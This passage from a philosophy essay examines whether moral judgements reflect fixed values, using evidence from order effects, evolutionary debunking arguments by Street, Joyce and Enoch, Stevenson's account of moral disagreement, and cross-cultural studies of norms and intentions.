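With r = 0.2, a total from nine tests has a reliability of 9 × 0.2 / (1 + 8 × 0.2), or about 0.7. Two sets of nine tests would put the children in much the same order, even though two single tests would not. People's answers to value surveys may be stable partly because of the same averaging, since these surveys usually measure each value with several questions.

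The order effect does not follow this pattern. Ratings of Switch varied between people with a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, and nearly 700 people saw it in each position. If the order made no difference to the errors, the two averages would rarely differ by more than about 0.17, but they differed by 1.0. More participants would not remove this difference, because averaging only cancels errors that point in different directions. With the gambles, random mistakes should also have led a fair number of people to choose the long shot and put a higher price on the safe bet, but few did. Taking more care made no difference to the order and framing effects.

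A defender of fixed values can reply that the inconsistency is a systematic error. Lukewarm water feels cool to a hand that has just been in hot water, even though the water has a definite temperature. Similarly, each person may have a true rating of Switch that thinking about Push distorts. But we can check the water with a thermometer, and we would need a similar independent measure to tell which rating of Switch is distorted. We might trust the rating people give when they see Switch first, but a rating given after thinking about a related case could be better informed.

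The most promising substitute is to show people their own inconsistency and ask what they make of it. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, then showed them where they had broken those rules. Participants changed their choices more often than they gave up the rules, which suggests that they regarded the choices as mistakes. Researchers could likewise show both results to philosophers who had treated Switch and Push alike in one order and differently in the other. If the philosophers mostly settled on the same answer, that would be good evidence of an underlying value, but if their answer depended on which result they saw first, that would be evidence that they were still constructing it. The experiments on order didn't show people their inconsistencies, and 15 seconds of reflection is a poor replacement for doing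 so.

For now, the systematic shifts are strong evidence against the idea that everyone's moral verdicts follow from a precise and complete ranking of outcomes. They are much weaker evidence against the idea that people have basic desires, since someone can want to save lives and hate the thought of pushing a man to his death without having settled how the two compare.

Some systematic differences in behaviour are compatible with fixed values. Alain Cohn and colleagues (*Civic Honesty Around the Globe*, 2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels, post offices and other public places in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner of 40 per cent of the wallets without money and 51 per cent of those with some. In the three countries where the researchers also tried a larger sum, the figure rose to 72 per cent, and people there were more likely to return a wallet if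 it also held a key, which was useful only to the owner. Their behaviour varied with how much the owner stood to lose, or how much like a thief they would feel if they kept the wallet. Most people would give either as a reason for returning it, but hardly anyone would give the order of two questions as a reason for thinking that a man may divert a boxcar.

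## Whether an evolutionary explanation discredits a moral judgement

If someone learns that she condemned diverting the boxcar partly because a researcher had just asked her about pushing a man, she has a reason to reconsider. She might wonder whether to reconsider her condemnation of theft too when she learns that natural selection helps explain it.

The usual objection is that the origin of a belief doesn't settle whether it is true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease that supposedly causes self-loathing. Even if they did, anyone who rejects those views still has to find something wrong with his reasons. Confusing what caused a belief with the reasons for it is known as the genetic fallacy.

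But some causes do count against a belief. The philosopher Richard Joyce, in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), imagines a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost the Battle of Waterloo. If you found out that somebody had slipped you this pill, and that you had no other grounds for your belief, you should stop being confident in it until you had checked. Napoleon did lose, so your belief would be true, but you would have no good reason to hold it.

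### What a debunking argument has to show

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief loses its support once we see what caused it. Korman explains in *Debunking arguments* that philosophers use such arguments against beliefs about colour, free will, mathematics and religion as well as morality. According to Kahane, they need two premises. One is that a certain cause explains the belief, and the other is that this cause is "off track", meaning it does not respond to the truth. His example is a doting mother who would admire her son whether he did one thing or the opposite.

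We can put the idea in terms of odds:

odds after hearing the belief = odds before × P(belief, if true) ÷ P(belief, if false)

Suppose the odds that a man's latest business deal was honest are even. If his mother praises 90 per cent of his honest deals and 30 per cent of his dishonest ones, her praise multiplies those odds by 3. If she praises every deal, her praise leaves the odds even, so it isn't evidence that the deal was honest or that it was dishonest. Likewise, a debunking argument can remove the support for a belief but can't show that the belief is false.

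A belief with a bad origin may have other support. Marx might have formed his views because of his skin condition and later found good arguments for them. But in ethics people run out of arguments quickly. Hume observed that a man asked why he hates pain can give no reason. Similarly, someone who thinks pain is bad in itself can appeal to little except that it seems so. If a debunking argument discredits that impression, the belief may have no support left.

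The formula is awkward to apply to basic moral claims, because it requires us to estimate how likely we would be to believe them if they were false. If torturing people for fun is wrong, it is hard to make sense of a world just like ours in which it isn't. Debunkers can avoid this problem by keeping the moral truth fixed and varying the beliefs. Darwin wrote that if people had evolved to live like hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". These women would be as sure of their duty as we are of ours, so our certainty alone can't show that we are right.

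### A dilemma for realists

Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) gives the best-known argument of this kind. It targets realists, who hold, as Vavova puts it in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, that what is valuable is valuable whether or not we happen to value it. Antirealists can agree that a person may be wrong about what is good. They deny only that there are truths about value independent of all the attitudes people have or would have after reflection.

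Street begins by claiming that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People nearly everywhere think they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return good treatment. Hardly anyone thinks altruists deserve punishment. Ancestors who felt drawn to attack their children would have left few descendants. In her view, selection acted on simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than producing genes that encode opinions. These tendencies later influenced the judgements people could put into words. If we had evolved more like lions, males would often feel that killing another male's offspring was called for, and our considered moral views would probably be different too.

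A realist has to say how this influence relates to the independent truths about value. One option is to say there is no relation. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides carry the boat, which could get there only by luck. Similarly, if selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever helped them reproduce, and this had nothing to do with what is really valuable, then most of our moral beliefs are probably false, which few realists want to accept.

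The other option is that selection favoured people who could recognise moral truths, much as it favoured people who could recognise predators. Street calls this the tracking account and treats it as a scientific hypothesis that competes with others. She proposes instead that moral judgements helped our ancestors by linking situations to useful responses. A hot surface makes us pull back a hand, and the thought that a neighbour has helped us makes us feel that we should help him. People who felt they ought to look after their children did so, and therefore left more descendants. This explains why the feeling is common, but doesn't show whether it is correct.

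Street thinks her hypothesis is simpler because it does not need independent moral truths. How it works is also clearer. Someone who fails to notice a fire may burn, but moral truths can't physically injure anyone, so it is hard to see how failing to notice one would have hurt our ancestors unless it changed what they did. Her hypothesis also explains more. People tend to favour members of their own group over outsiders, which makes sense if insiders were more likely to be relatives or to return favours. A realist who thinks outsiders matter just as much can't explain this tendency by saying that our ancestors recognised a moral truth.

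A realist might suggest that our grasp of moral truth is a by-product of some other ability, just as we can do astrophysics although selection did not favour people for doing it. Street replies that astrophysics extends an ability to learn about our physical surroundings, which helped our ancestors because it was accurate. If the ability behind moral knowledge did not already track moral truths, it would be remarkable luck that it came to do so. If it did, the realist is relying on the tracking account again.

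Street's case against the tracking account is convincing, but it is less clear how much of our moral thinking natural selection explains. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the evolutionary hypotheses that she and Joyce rely on. These doubts may not help realists much. Kahane points out that if our moral tendencies came from random genetic change instead of selection, they would have even less to do with the truth. Street herself says that her dilemma does not depend on Darwin, since any good scientific explanation of our values that does not mention moral truths would raise the same difficulty. The learning account of values is an explanation of this kind. If a woman cares about honesty because her father praised her for it, we can ask what his praise had to do with moral truth. If the answer is that he knew honesty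 was good, we can ask how he knew.

### Joyce's conclusion

Joyce similarly argues that the best account of how our moral sense evolved doesn't depend on any act ever having really been right or wrong. He concludes that we have no grounds for keeping our moral beliefs, just as we would have no grounds for keeping a belief about Waterloo once we discovered that a pill had caused it.

Street thinks it is implausible that nearly all our values are mistaken, so she rejects the realism that leads to this result. If what is valuable depends on our attitudes, selection can have shaped those attitudes without leading us away from the truth, and we can still know that cruelty is wrong. Joyce thinks this solution misdescribes what people mean. On his view, someone who says that stealing is wrong means that a thief has a reason not to steal, regardless of what the thief wants or cares about. Joyce concludes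 that we can't defend moral claims by making them depend on attitudes, and that we aren't justified in believing them.

According to Walsh's *Evolutionary Ethics without the Error*, Joyce also argues that nothing in the natural world could make demands that bind people regardless of their desires. Together with his first argument, this leads Joyce to an error theory, the view that ordinary moral talk presupposes moral facts that don't exist. Walsh accepts that we experience moral demands as binding, but denies that they must bind every possible agent, whatever their psychology. He thinks our sense that we can't opt out comes from our own motives, so it doesn't require moral facts.

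Joyce suggests that people might keep morality as a useful fiction, because thinking of theft as forbidden helps them resist temptation. This advice assumes that they have reasons to do what serves their purposes. He thinks those reasons depend on their desires, so his argument doesn't undermine them. A realist about all reasons can't say this, because on that view every reason for action is independent of our attitudes. Kahane observes that the argument then threatens our belief that we have a reason to adopt a useful fiction, or to do anything else.

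### If survival is good

Realists can accept Street's explanation of why we have our values and still deny that those values could be true only by great luck. Even if moral truth played no part in selection, it does not follow that selection was unlikely to lead us towards it. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* claims that debunkers rely on an ambiguity between a harmless truth and a damaging falsehood.

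Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, explains how evolved attitudes could match moral truths although neither influences the other. He assumes that survival is usually good, perhaps only because it makes other good things possible. Selection gave our ancestors attitudes that helped them survive, such as wanting to protect their children and to cooperate with neighbours. If survival is good, attitudes that favour it will often be correct, even if nobody ever perceived a moral truth.

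Enoch admits that some luck remains, since what selection favoured also happens to be good. But he thinks this is better than leaving every match between a moral belief and a moral truth unexplained. He also thinks there is not much to explain, because people get a great deal wrong about morality and have improved their views by reasoning.

One objection to Enoch's assumption that survival is good is that selection would have given us this belief even if it were false. Enoch can answer that we have the same problem with our senses. We can't show that eyesight is reliable without using it, yet we don't conclude that it is unreliable. This answer is fair up to a point, but the best explanation of why eyes evolved includes the predators and fruit that our ancestors saw, whereas the best explanation of why they valued survival does not include its being good.

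Darwin's bee-like people could also use Enoch's argument, reasoning that survival is good, that killing surplus brothers helps the hive survive, and that their sense of duty is therefore probably roughly correct. Enoch might reply that they would be partly right, since they too would value their community's survival. But then his argument supports only a very rough match between evolved attitudes and the truth, which is not enough to determine whether keeping a wallet is wrong. He shows that realists who already trust some of their values can reconcile their realism with evolution, but he offers much less to someone who has begun to doubt all of their values.

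### Steering by reason

People can use reason to correct the moral beliefs that selection gave them. Someone might stop condemning homosexuality, for example, because she believes that harmless acts are not wrong. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But she thinks, like Huppert, that we question some moral beliefs only by relying on others, and she denies that such reflection can help a realist. If selection also distorted the belief that harmless acts are not wrong, a person who relies on it is using one distorted belief to correct another. Making our beliefs consistent doesn't make them true if most of them were false to begin with.

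Mathematics seems to show that people can reason beyond what evolution required of them. Our ancestors perhaps needed to count no more than a few dozen berries or enemies, but their descendants proved theorems about infinite sets. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* argues that a purely scientific account of our moral beliefs may be incomplete, just as an account of competent mathematical beliefs would be if it didn't mention that people had good reasons for them. If there are moral truths and people sometimes recognise them, that recognition partly explains their moral beliefs.

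That "if" is doubtful, and the comparison with arithmetic supports morality less than it seems to. Someone who thought that three lions minus two lions left none would have been in danger, so selection favoured getting simple arithmetic right. We have no similar explanation of why it would have favoured getting simple moral truths right, rather than just getting people to act in useful ways. Still, Street's reply to the sailor works only if nearly all of our starting points are unreliable. If some of them came from culture or experience and happen to be sound, we could reflect on those to correct the rest, though a realist would need to say which ones they are.

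### Debunking only some intuitions

The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene use evolution more selectively. Both are utilitarians, who think we should do whatever produces the most well-being overall. Utilitarianism implies that it is right to push one man in front of a boxcar to save five, but most people disagree. Greene suggests that our ancestors long lived with violence at close quarters and evolved a strong aversion to it, whereas nobody could kill by pulling a lever until recently. Singer argues that it doesn't matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. They conclude that we should distrust the intuition against pushing, along with much of the non-utilitarian ethics that relies on such intuitions.

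The aversion to pushing someone to their death may not have evolved, since Cushman thinks that people learn it in childhood from the bad results of pushing. This would make little difference to the argument for discounting the aversion, because neither natural selection nor being told off for shoving as a child shows that pushing is worse than pulling a lever. But the argument also depends on the judgement that the method of killing is morally irrelevant, and evolution doesn't establish this. If we already accept that judgement, we have a reason to discount the intuition whatever caused it. If we think that using your own hands does matter, we will say that selection or childhood taught us to notice it.

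Greene applies the same reasoning to charity. We feel bound to help a child drowning in front of us but not one starving on another continent, and he suggests that this is only because our ancestors never dealt with people so far away. He finds it uncomfortable to defend a life of luxury by appealing to an accident of evolution. Kahane replies that our concern for the child in front of us is also an accident of evolution, so an egoist could find it uncomfortable to make sacrifices for her. We can't infer whether to care about everyone or no one from the fact that evolution explains why we care about some people and not others.

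Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter argue that evolution also undermines the egoist's intuition that we should put ourselves first, because selection would make animals care especially about their own pain and death whether or not they had any special reason to.

Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek think an evolutionary explanation does not discredit one principle, that we should give equal weight to everyone's good. Selection favours concern for relatives and for people who return favours, and a person who cared equally about every stranger would probably have left fewer descendants than others. They argue that if selection did not produce the principle, reason must have.

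Kahane answers this with the example of a man who feels driven to count the blades of grass in his garden. A visitor tells him that there is nothing special about his garden, so he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting the grass in his garden is pointless, so is counting the rest. Likewise, if evolution discredits our concern for our families, we can't justify that concern by extending it to everyone. The principle also gives no guidance until we say what is good for people, and the beliefs that pleasure is good and pain is bad are among the easiest to explain by evolution. *Evolution and impartiality* (Kahane 2014) turns this into a dilemma. If evolution discredits the idea that we may favour our own families, it also discredits the conviction that suffering is bad. If we can defend that conviction, the case against favouring our families fails.

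A utilitarian could reply that we don't need intuition to know that pain is bad, because we find out by feeling it. Street answers by pointing to patients who report, after taking certain drugs, that they have the same sensation as before but that it no longer bothers them. If we count that sensation as pain, it is hard to see what reason they have to get rid of it, apart from any injury causing it. If we say that it stopped being pain when it stopped bothering them, then pain is bad at least partly because we dislike it, so its badness is not independent of our attitudes. This answer works well against a realist who says that pain would be bad however people felt about it. A utilitarian could still accept the more modest view that suffering is bad for anyone who minds it, but would then be an antirealist about suffering in Street's sense.

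An odder problem with selective debunking, as Kahane points out, is that it works only against realists, because only they think that an intuition has to match an independent truth. A person who holds that her deepest concerns are the source of what is valuable for her can hear Greene's explanation of her aversion to pushing people and reply that it is still her aversion. But if he convinced her of realism, she might have to become a utilitarian.

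Kahane doubts that any familiar theory would be left if we removed every value that evolution explains. He speculates that we might have to stop caring about well-being altogether. The selective argument might work if we had an independent test of which intuitions were reliable, but that test would have to come from outside evolutionary theory.

### Learning where guilt came from

Suppose the finder who kept the wallet reads that natural selection favoured guilt because it led people to make amends with partners they needed. She then has to decide whether she still endorses her guilt.

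The debunking argument applies first to the judgement that usually comes with the feeling, that she did wrong, because a feeling can't be true or false. If she is a realist, she thinks that keeping the money was wrong whatever anyone feels about it, and until now she has treated her strong sense of its wrongness as evidence. She has just learned that she would probably have had that sense whether or not it was wrong. She can look for other evidence, such as the owner needing the money for his rent, but selection made people care about one another, and that is part of why she believes his hardship matters. Unless she accepts something like Enoch's argument, she should become less confident that she did wrong.

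The argument gives her no evidence that she did nothing wrong, so she should not become confident of that. She also doesn't have to lose all confidence in her judgement at once. Kahane notes that values vary too much across societies for evolution to explain all of them directly, and suggests that the loss of justification might be in proportion to evolution's influence. He also warns that anyone who gives up on value by mistake may fail to respond to things that really matter, which gives her a reason not to rush.

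If the finder thinks that values depend on attitudes, she has less to worry about, because she never took her guilt as evidence of a fact that holds regardless of what anyone cares about. On one such view, which Street gives as an example, a judgement about a person's reasons is true if that person would still hold it after examining all her values in light of each other. So the finder asks whether, given what she now knows, she still wants to be someone who minds taking a stranger's money. She may find that she does, because she would hate others to treat her that way and admires people who are honest when nobody is looking. Those attitudes also have evolutionary or personal histories, but on this view every attitude has a history, and having one isn't a defect. Parents who learn why selection favoured love for one's children don't usually see it as a reason to love them less.

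The origin of guilt can still matter to her if it reveals something she objects to. Perhaps she notices that she feels terrible about letting down colleagues who could help her career and hardly anything about letting down the office cleaner. We would expect roughly this if guilt evolved to protect useful relationships, and once she sees it she may decide that she ought to care about the cleaner too. A realist could make the same correction, but would add that the cleaner mattered all along, whether or not anyone's values implied it. The finder might also dislike the thought that her ancestors' interests shaped her conscience. That would give her a reason to distrust it, but only because she values independence.

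This view has its own problems. People who had evolved like lions might examine all their values together and still approve of killing a rival's children, and on Street's view no independent standard would make them wrong. Many realists find that as hard to accept as scepticism. The test may also fail to give a definite answer. If the order in which philosophers consider two cases affects their judgement of both, the order in which a person examines her values could affect which ones she keeps. And if Byrnes is right that people endorse desires partly because those they admire would approve, the finder might stand by her guilt with one group of friends and disown it with another. A realist would see that as one more influence with no clear connection to the truth, while for an antirealist it could mean that there is no single answer to what the finder values on reflection.

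If she still stands by her honesty, it is one of her terminal values in the sense that she endorses it on reflection, even if her guilt is an executed adaptation. A person can also have an evolved response without endorsing it. The careful driver who hit a child may stop endorsing his guilt once he learns why guilt so easily outlasts its usefulness, and still be glad to be someone who grieves for the child.

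## What people disagree about when they disagree about ethics

Someone else could examine his values as carefully as the finder examined hers and decide that keeping a stranger's money is fine. Whether one of them is mistaken depends on what they disagree about. The possibilities are easiest to tell apart in a case where nobody was harmed.

Suppose a village has a rule against fishing in its lake on the anniversary of a ferry accident that drowned eleven people. One year Peter goes out alone that day and catches two trout. The lake has plenty of fish, and none of the bereaved families saw him. Only Ruth and Martin, two members of the village council, know, because they met him on the path. Ruth wants the council to fine him, and Martin wants to leave him alone.

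### Four explanations of the dispute

Ruth and Martin may have different terminal values. Perhaps Ruth wants people who break a serious rule to be punished, whether or not the fine does any good, while Martin only wants to prevent suffering. They could then agree about everything Peter did and everything a fine would lead to, and still disagree about whether to fine him. Proof that fines deter nobody wouldn't change Ruth's mind, because she never wanted the fine as a deterrent. Arguing might help them discover where they differ, but it probably wouldn't lead them to agree.

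They may instead disagree about the facts. Ruth may think that if the council ignores Peter, others will fish next year and the day of mourning will die out, which would hurt the families. Martin may think that nobody will copy Peter because nobody knows what he did. If both of them care only about the families, evidence should end the dispute, starting with what happened the last time the council let someone off. Disputes about harmless acts may be factual more often than they seem, since the students in Royzman's study who condemned the brother and sister doubted that the act was harmless.

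On the evolutionary view, Ruth and Martin may have the same responses, triggered by different cues. Both get angry at people who flout a rule that everyone else keeps, and both feel protective towards one man facing a group. But Ruth is thinking of the names on the memorial, while Martin is picturing Peter in front of the council. Martin may also be lenient because Peter is his cousin. If so, their verdicts should change when the cues change, even if the consequences stay the same. Ruth should be more lenient if she has to tell Peter about the fine in person, and Martin should be stricter with a man from a family he dislikes. An argument could end the dispute by getting them to think about the same things, but the dispute might return the next time Ruth walked past the memorial.

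On the learning account, the difference may come from whose approval they have wanted. Ruth grew up among people who admired anyone who stood up for the village's customs, and Martin among people who laughed at busybodies. If Approval Reward works as Byrnes thinks, who makes an argument will matter a great deal. Ruth might dismiss Martin's reasons, then start to doubt her view when an aunt she admires calls the fine petty. Her view would be more likely to change over months, as her friends changed, than during one evening's debate.

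More than one of these explanations may be true, and some evidence fits several of them. If Ruth still wants the fine after Martin has answered all her points about consequences, the cause could be a terminal value or a triggered response. Her reaction to a different offender would be more informative. If she values punishing rule-breakers, she should want to fine her own cousin too, even if she also feels sorry for him.

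### Disagreement in belief and in attitude

In *Facts and Values* (1963), the American philosopher Charles Stevenson distinguishes disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Two doctors disagree in belief if they give incompatible explanations of an illness and each wants to challenge the other's. Two friends disagree in attitude if one likes a restaurant that the other doesn't and each tries to change the other's preference. If the friends are to eat together, they can't satisfy both preferences.

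People can also disagree in belief about attitudes. If Ruth thinks most villagers would support a fine and Martin thinks they wouldn't, a survey could settle who is right. It would not settle whether to fine Peter, unless Ruth and Martin had already agreed to do what most villagers want.

Stevenson thinks that moral disputes usually involve disagreement in both belief and attitude, but that the disagreement in attitude determines which facts are relevant and when the argument ends. In his example, a union says that a company ought to raise wages and the company disagrees. They may argue about the cost of living or the company's profits, because these facts could change someone's attitude to the raise. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will call this irrelevant, because it is unlikely to change anyone's attitude. If the company comes to favour the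 raise, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living, even if the two sides still disagree about it.

So science can end a moral dispute only if agreeing about the facts leads people to agree in attitude. Stevenson thinks it often may, as when a child stops wanting to touch a live coal once he believes it will burn him. But two people could share all their beliefs, make no errors of reasoning, and still differ in attitude because of temperament, early training or social status. Stevenson doesn't say how often this happens. He thinks it is useful to assume that facts will settle a dispute, since people then look for mistakes in their beliefs instead of trying to sway each other with speeches. But he sees no evidence that the assumption is always true.

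People can come to favour the same thing without agreeing morally. If the company favours the raise only because it fears a strike, the argument will stop, but the union will hardly think the company now agrees about what is right. Stevenson's account therefore has to distinguish moral approval from other ways of favouring something. If Machery and Mallon are right that not every society separates moral norms from other norms, it may be hard to draw that distinction in a way that applies to everyone.

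### Whether Ruth and Martin contradict each other

Suppose Ruth says Peter deserves a fine and Martin says he doesn't. Moral realists can say that the two hold conflicting beliefs and one of them is wrong. If "Peter deserves a fine" only meant "I disapprove of letting Peter off", both could be right, just as two people of different ages can both state their own age correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement* (2021) notes that critics often object to such definitions because they imply that obvious disagreements are illusory.

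Stevenson avoids this objection by arguing that Ruth is mainly trying to get Martin to share her attitude, not to report it. He compares the difference between earlier theories and his own to the difference between "describing a desert and irrigating it". On his view, Ruth and Martin are opposed even if none of the beliefs they express contradict each other, because the council can't both fine Peter and leave him alone.

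People who think that moral judgements are evolved responses can say much the same. If coriander tastes fresh to one person and soapy to another, neither has made a mistake. Those two people can cook separate dinners, but Ruth and Martin have to reach one decision, so they have something to argue about even if there is no fact about which of them is right.

But an evolved response can also include a belief. Fear of a snake usually comes with the belief that it is dangerous, and that belief is false if the snake is harmless. If Joyce is right that moral claims are about reasons that don't depend on anyone's desires, Ruth and Martin do contradict each other, even though their tendency to think this way evolved. So we can't tell whether people who judge differently contradict each other just from the claim that moral judgements are executed adaptations.

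When two people genuinely disagree, philosophers often infer that they mean the same things by their words. Plunkett and Sundell (2013) examine this inference in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* and point out that people can also disagree about how to use a word. Suppose Peter insults the dead, and Ruth counts this as harm but Martin doesn't. "Peter harmed nobody" is then false in her sense and true in his. Explaining the two senses wouldn't end their dispute, because a council's definition of harm may determine whom it punishes.

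### Moral codes and ways of life

In *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), the philosopher J. L. Mackie used the variation in moral codes between societies, periods and classes to argue against objective values. He accepted that disagreement alone proves very little, since scientists disagree about questions that have answers. But he thought scientists disagree because they draw speculative conclusions from inadequate evidence, whereas moral codes reflect ways of life. In his view, people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He found this more plausible than the idea that people everywhere perceive objective values but most perceive them very badly.

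Mackie's explanation of monogamy would be just as good if there were moral facts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. So it supports only the weaker claim that we don't need moral facts to explain why moral codes differ. This is close to what Street says about evolution, and it troubles realists only if nothing else requires moral facts either. Some realists think moral facts are needed to explain agreement that people reached after long dispute, as with slavery, and suggest that people were discovering the truth. A follower of Mackie would have to explain this agreement by changes in how people lived.

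Realists also doubt that people disagree as deeply as their moral codes suggest. A society that allows polygamy and one that forbids it may be applying the same principle in different conditions. People may also resist a moral conclusion because accepting it would cost them money or make them look bad, and they have such motives less often in chemistry. Derek Parfit argued that people have pursued moral reasoning without religion for only a short time, so it is too early to conclude that they will never agree. In *How Is Moral Disagreement a Problem for Realism?*, Enoch says he is surprised that so many people think disagreement undermines realism at all.

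### Disagreements that survive agreement on the facts

John Doris and Alexandra Plakias (2008) looked for a real disagreement that would continue even if both sides knew the relevant facts and reasoned well. They chose a difference between the American South and North that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen had studied. Certain kinds of violence are more common among white people in the South, and Nisbett and Cohen attribute this to a culture of honour, which permits harsh responses to small insults. Many settlers in the South came from herding societies, such as parts of Scotland. A herd is easy to steal, so a man was safer if people expected him to retaliate violently.

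In one experiment, Cohen and Nisbett sent employers letters from an invented job applicant who admitted killing a man in a fight. The victim had boasted in a bar about sleeping with the applicant's fiancée. Companies in the South and West replied more sympathetically than companies in the North, but they showed no extra sympathy for an applicant who had stolen a car.

Doris and Plakias argue that ignorance and other obvious distortions don't account for the difference. But southerners may be more likely to believe that a man who ignores an insult will soon face something worse. This belief is factual, and it may be true where the police are far away. Unless we know that both groups expect the same consequences, we can't rule out a factual disagreement. Doris and Plakias call their conclusion tentative.

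The philosopher Richard Brandt (1954) tried to rule out factual disagreement in his study of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona. He found that the Hopi and white Americans differed in some basic moral attitudes, including their attitudes toward children's rough games with captured birds, and he could not trace these differences to other beliefs. Critics have questioned whether he understood Hopi beliefs well enough to be sure.

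Realists can also say that neither southerners nor the Hopi had examined their moral beliefs systematically, and that they might agree with their opponents if they did. This is hard to prove or refute, because philosophers haven't settled what counts as enough reflection, or whether strong emotion makes a moral judgement less reliable. Even professional philosophers' verdicts on the runaway boxcar depended partly on the order of the cases.

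### What sixty societies approve of

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse tried to measure how much moralities have in common. Curry's theory is that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. If so, people everywhere should approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour.

To test this, the researchers used an archive of anthropologists' writings on 60 societies chosen to represent the main regions of the world. They collected 3,460 paragraphs about ethics and norms from 603 sources. Two of them read every paragraph and noted whether it described any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. A third person, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant.

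| Behaviour | Societies with evidence of approval | Paragraphs approving | Paragraphs condemning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | 54 | 218 | 1 |
| Helping relatives | 47 | 214 | 0 |
| Helping one's group | 44 | 127 | 0 |
| Reciprocating | 43 | 151 | 0 |
| Respecting superiors | 35 | 133 | 0 |
| Being brave | 32 | 101 | 0 |
| Dividing disputed resources | 9 | 17 | 0 |

The behaviour counted as good in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid of anyone. According to other paragraphs, the Chuuk also approved of respecting property.

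These results make it hard to argue that a society could value just anything, but they are less complete than 961 out of 962 suggests. Seven behaviours in 60 societies make 420 combinations, and the researchers found evidence of approval for 264 of them, or 63 per cent. For the rest, the records didn't mention the behaviour or were too vague. The coders also counted a mere mention of "property rights" as approval. After allowing for chance, the third coder's initial decisions matched the others' only moderately, and poorly for dividing resources, although the coders never disagreed about whether a paragraph was approving or condemning.

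The categories are also very broad. Reciprocity includes both revenge and forgiving people who apologise, so a society that demands revenge and one that demands forgiveness can both count as approving of reciprocity. Helping one's group includes "adopting local conventions", whatever those are. A village that fined Peter and a village with no rule about the lake could easily get the same score.

Psychologists and philosophers who commented on the study made similar points. Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban argued that people bend shared norms to suit themselves. They described an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then divided their joint earnings. Although both believed in fairness, the player who had done more work thought it fairer to divide the money in proportion to work, while the other thought it fairer to divide it equally.

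The psychologist Paul Bloom objected that people moralise many things that have little to do with cooperation, such as sex and the treatment of the dead. Curry and colleagues replied that disposing of corpses protects public health, and that much of sexual morality may turn out to concern cooperation when it is better understood. They may be right, but if researchers can link almost any rule to cooperation after the fact, rules about sex or corpses can't count against the theory.

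Curry and colleagues could not measure how societies rank conflicting values, but had the impression that some put family above the group and others did the reverse. The philosopher David Wong gave an example from within a single tradition. Confucius said a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, whereas the later Confucian Xunzi said a son should follow righteousness rather than his father when the two conflict. Both thinkers valued family and opposed theft. If most moral disputes are like this one, people can share nearly all their values and still disagree constantly.

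### How much intentions matter

The coders recorded what people approve of, but not how they judge someone who breaks a rule. In *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions in moral judgment*, Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016) asked 322 people in ten societies to judge short stories in which someone hit a person, poisoned a well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Eight were small, traditional societies, including hunter-gatherers, herders and gardeners. The other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a village in Ukraine.

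In some versions the person acted on purpose, and in others by accident, for example by mistaking someone else's bag for their own. In other versions, participants learned whether the person had a motive for the act but not whether it was intentional. They rated how bad the act was, how much punishment or reward it deserved, and what it would do to the person's reputation.

Across all the societies, intention or a motive made the odds of a judgement one point harsher on the five-point scale about 5 times as high. The odds were 20 times as high for theft and 7 times as high for poisoning. The effect was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, but the researchers found no significant overall effect among the Himba of Namibia or the people of Yasawa in Fiji. Nearly everyone in Los Angeles would think it matters whether someone poisoned a village well deliberately, while in some of the other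 societies it made little or no difference to how harshly people judged the poisoner.

Of these acts, breaking a food taboo is most like Peter's. For that act, intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement by only 1.5, which could be due to chance, and the societies varied least in how much weight they gave intention. So the village might well blame Peter almost as much if he had forgotten the date.

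Participants also judged people who had a possible excuse for hitting someone. Every society accepted self-defence, and every society excused a man who had to get past someone to reach a bucket and put out a fire. No society excused a man because he believed, unlike the rest of his community, that hitting weak people to toughen them up was praiseworthy. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people nearly everywhere may therefore be objectivists about morality to some extent. That is possible, but someone who thinks morality depends on attitudes can also strongly disapprove of hitting the weak, and see no reason to excuse a man who doesn't.

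Dan Sperber, an anthropologist and cognitive scientist, wrote in *How not to combine ethnography and experiments in the study of moral judgment* that the study had serious theoretical and methodological weaknesses. Its small samples are one reason for caution. Each society had about 32 participants, who each judged four of these stories, so only about 16 people in a typical society judged, say, a theft with a clear intention or motive. The averages across societies are much more reliable than the results for one act in one place.

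Later work by Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) also suggests that the difference is less deep than it looks. People on Yasawa avoid speculating about others' thoughts, and they judged harmful accidents more harshly than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first got them to think about thoughts, they judged the failed attempts more harshly. Apparently they could give weight to intentions but usually didn't, as we would expect if people share certain responses and their culture affects which cues they attend to.

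### Shared psychology and status

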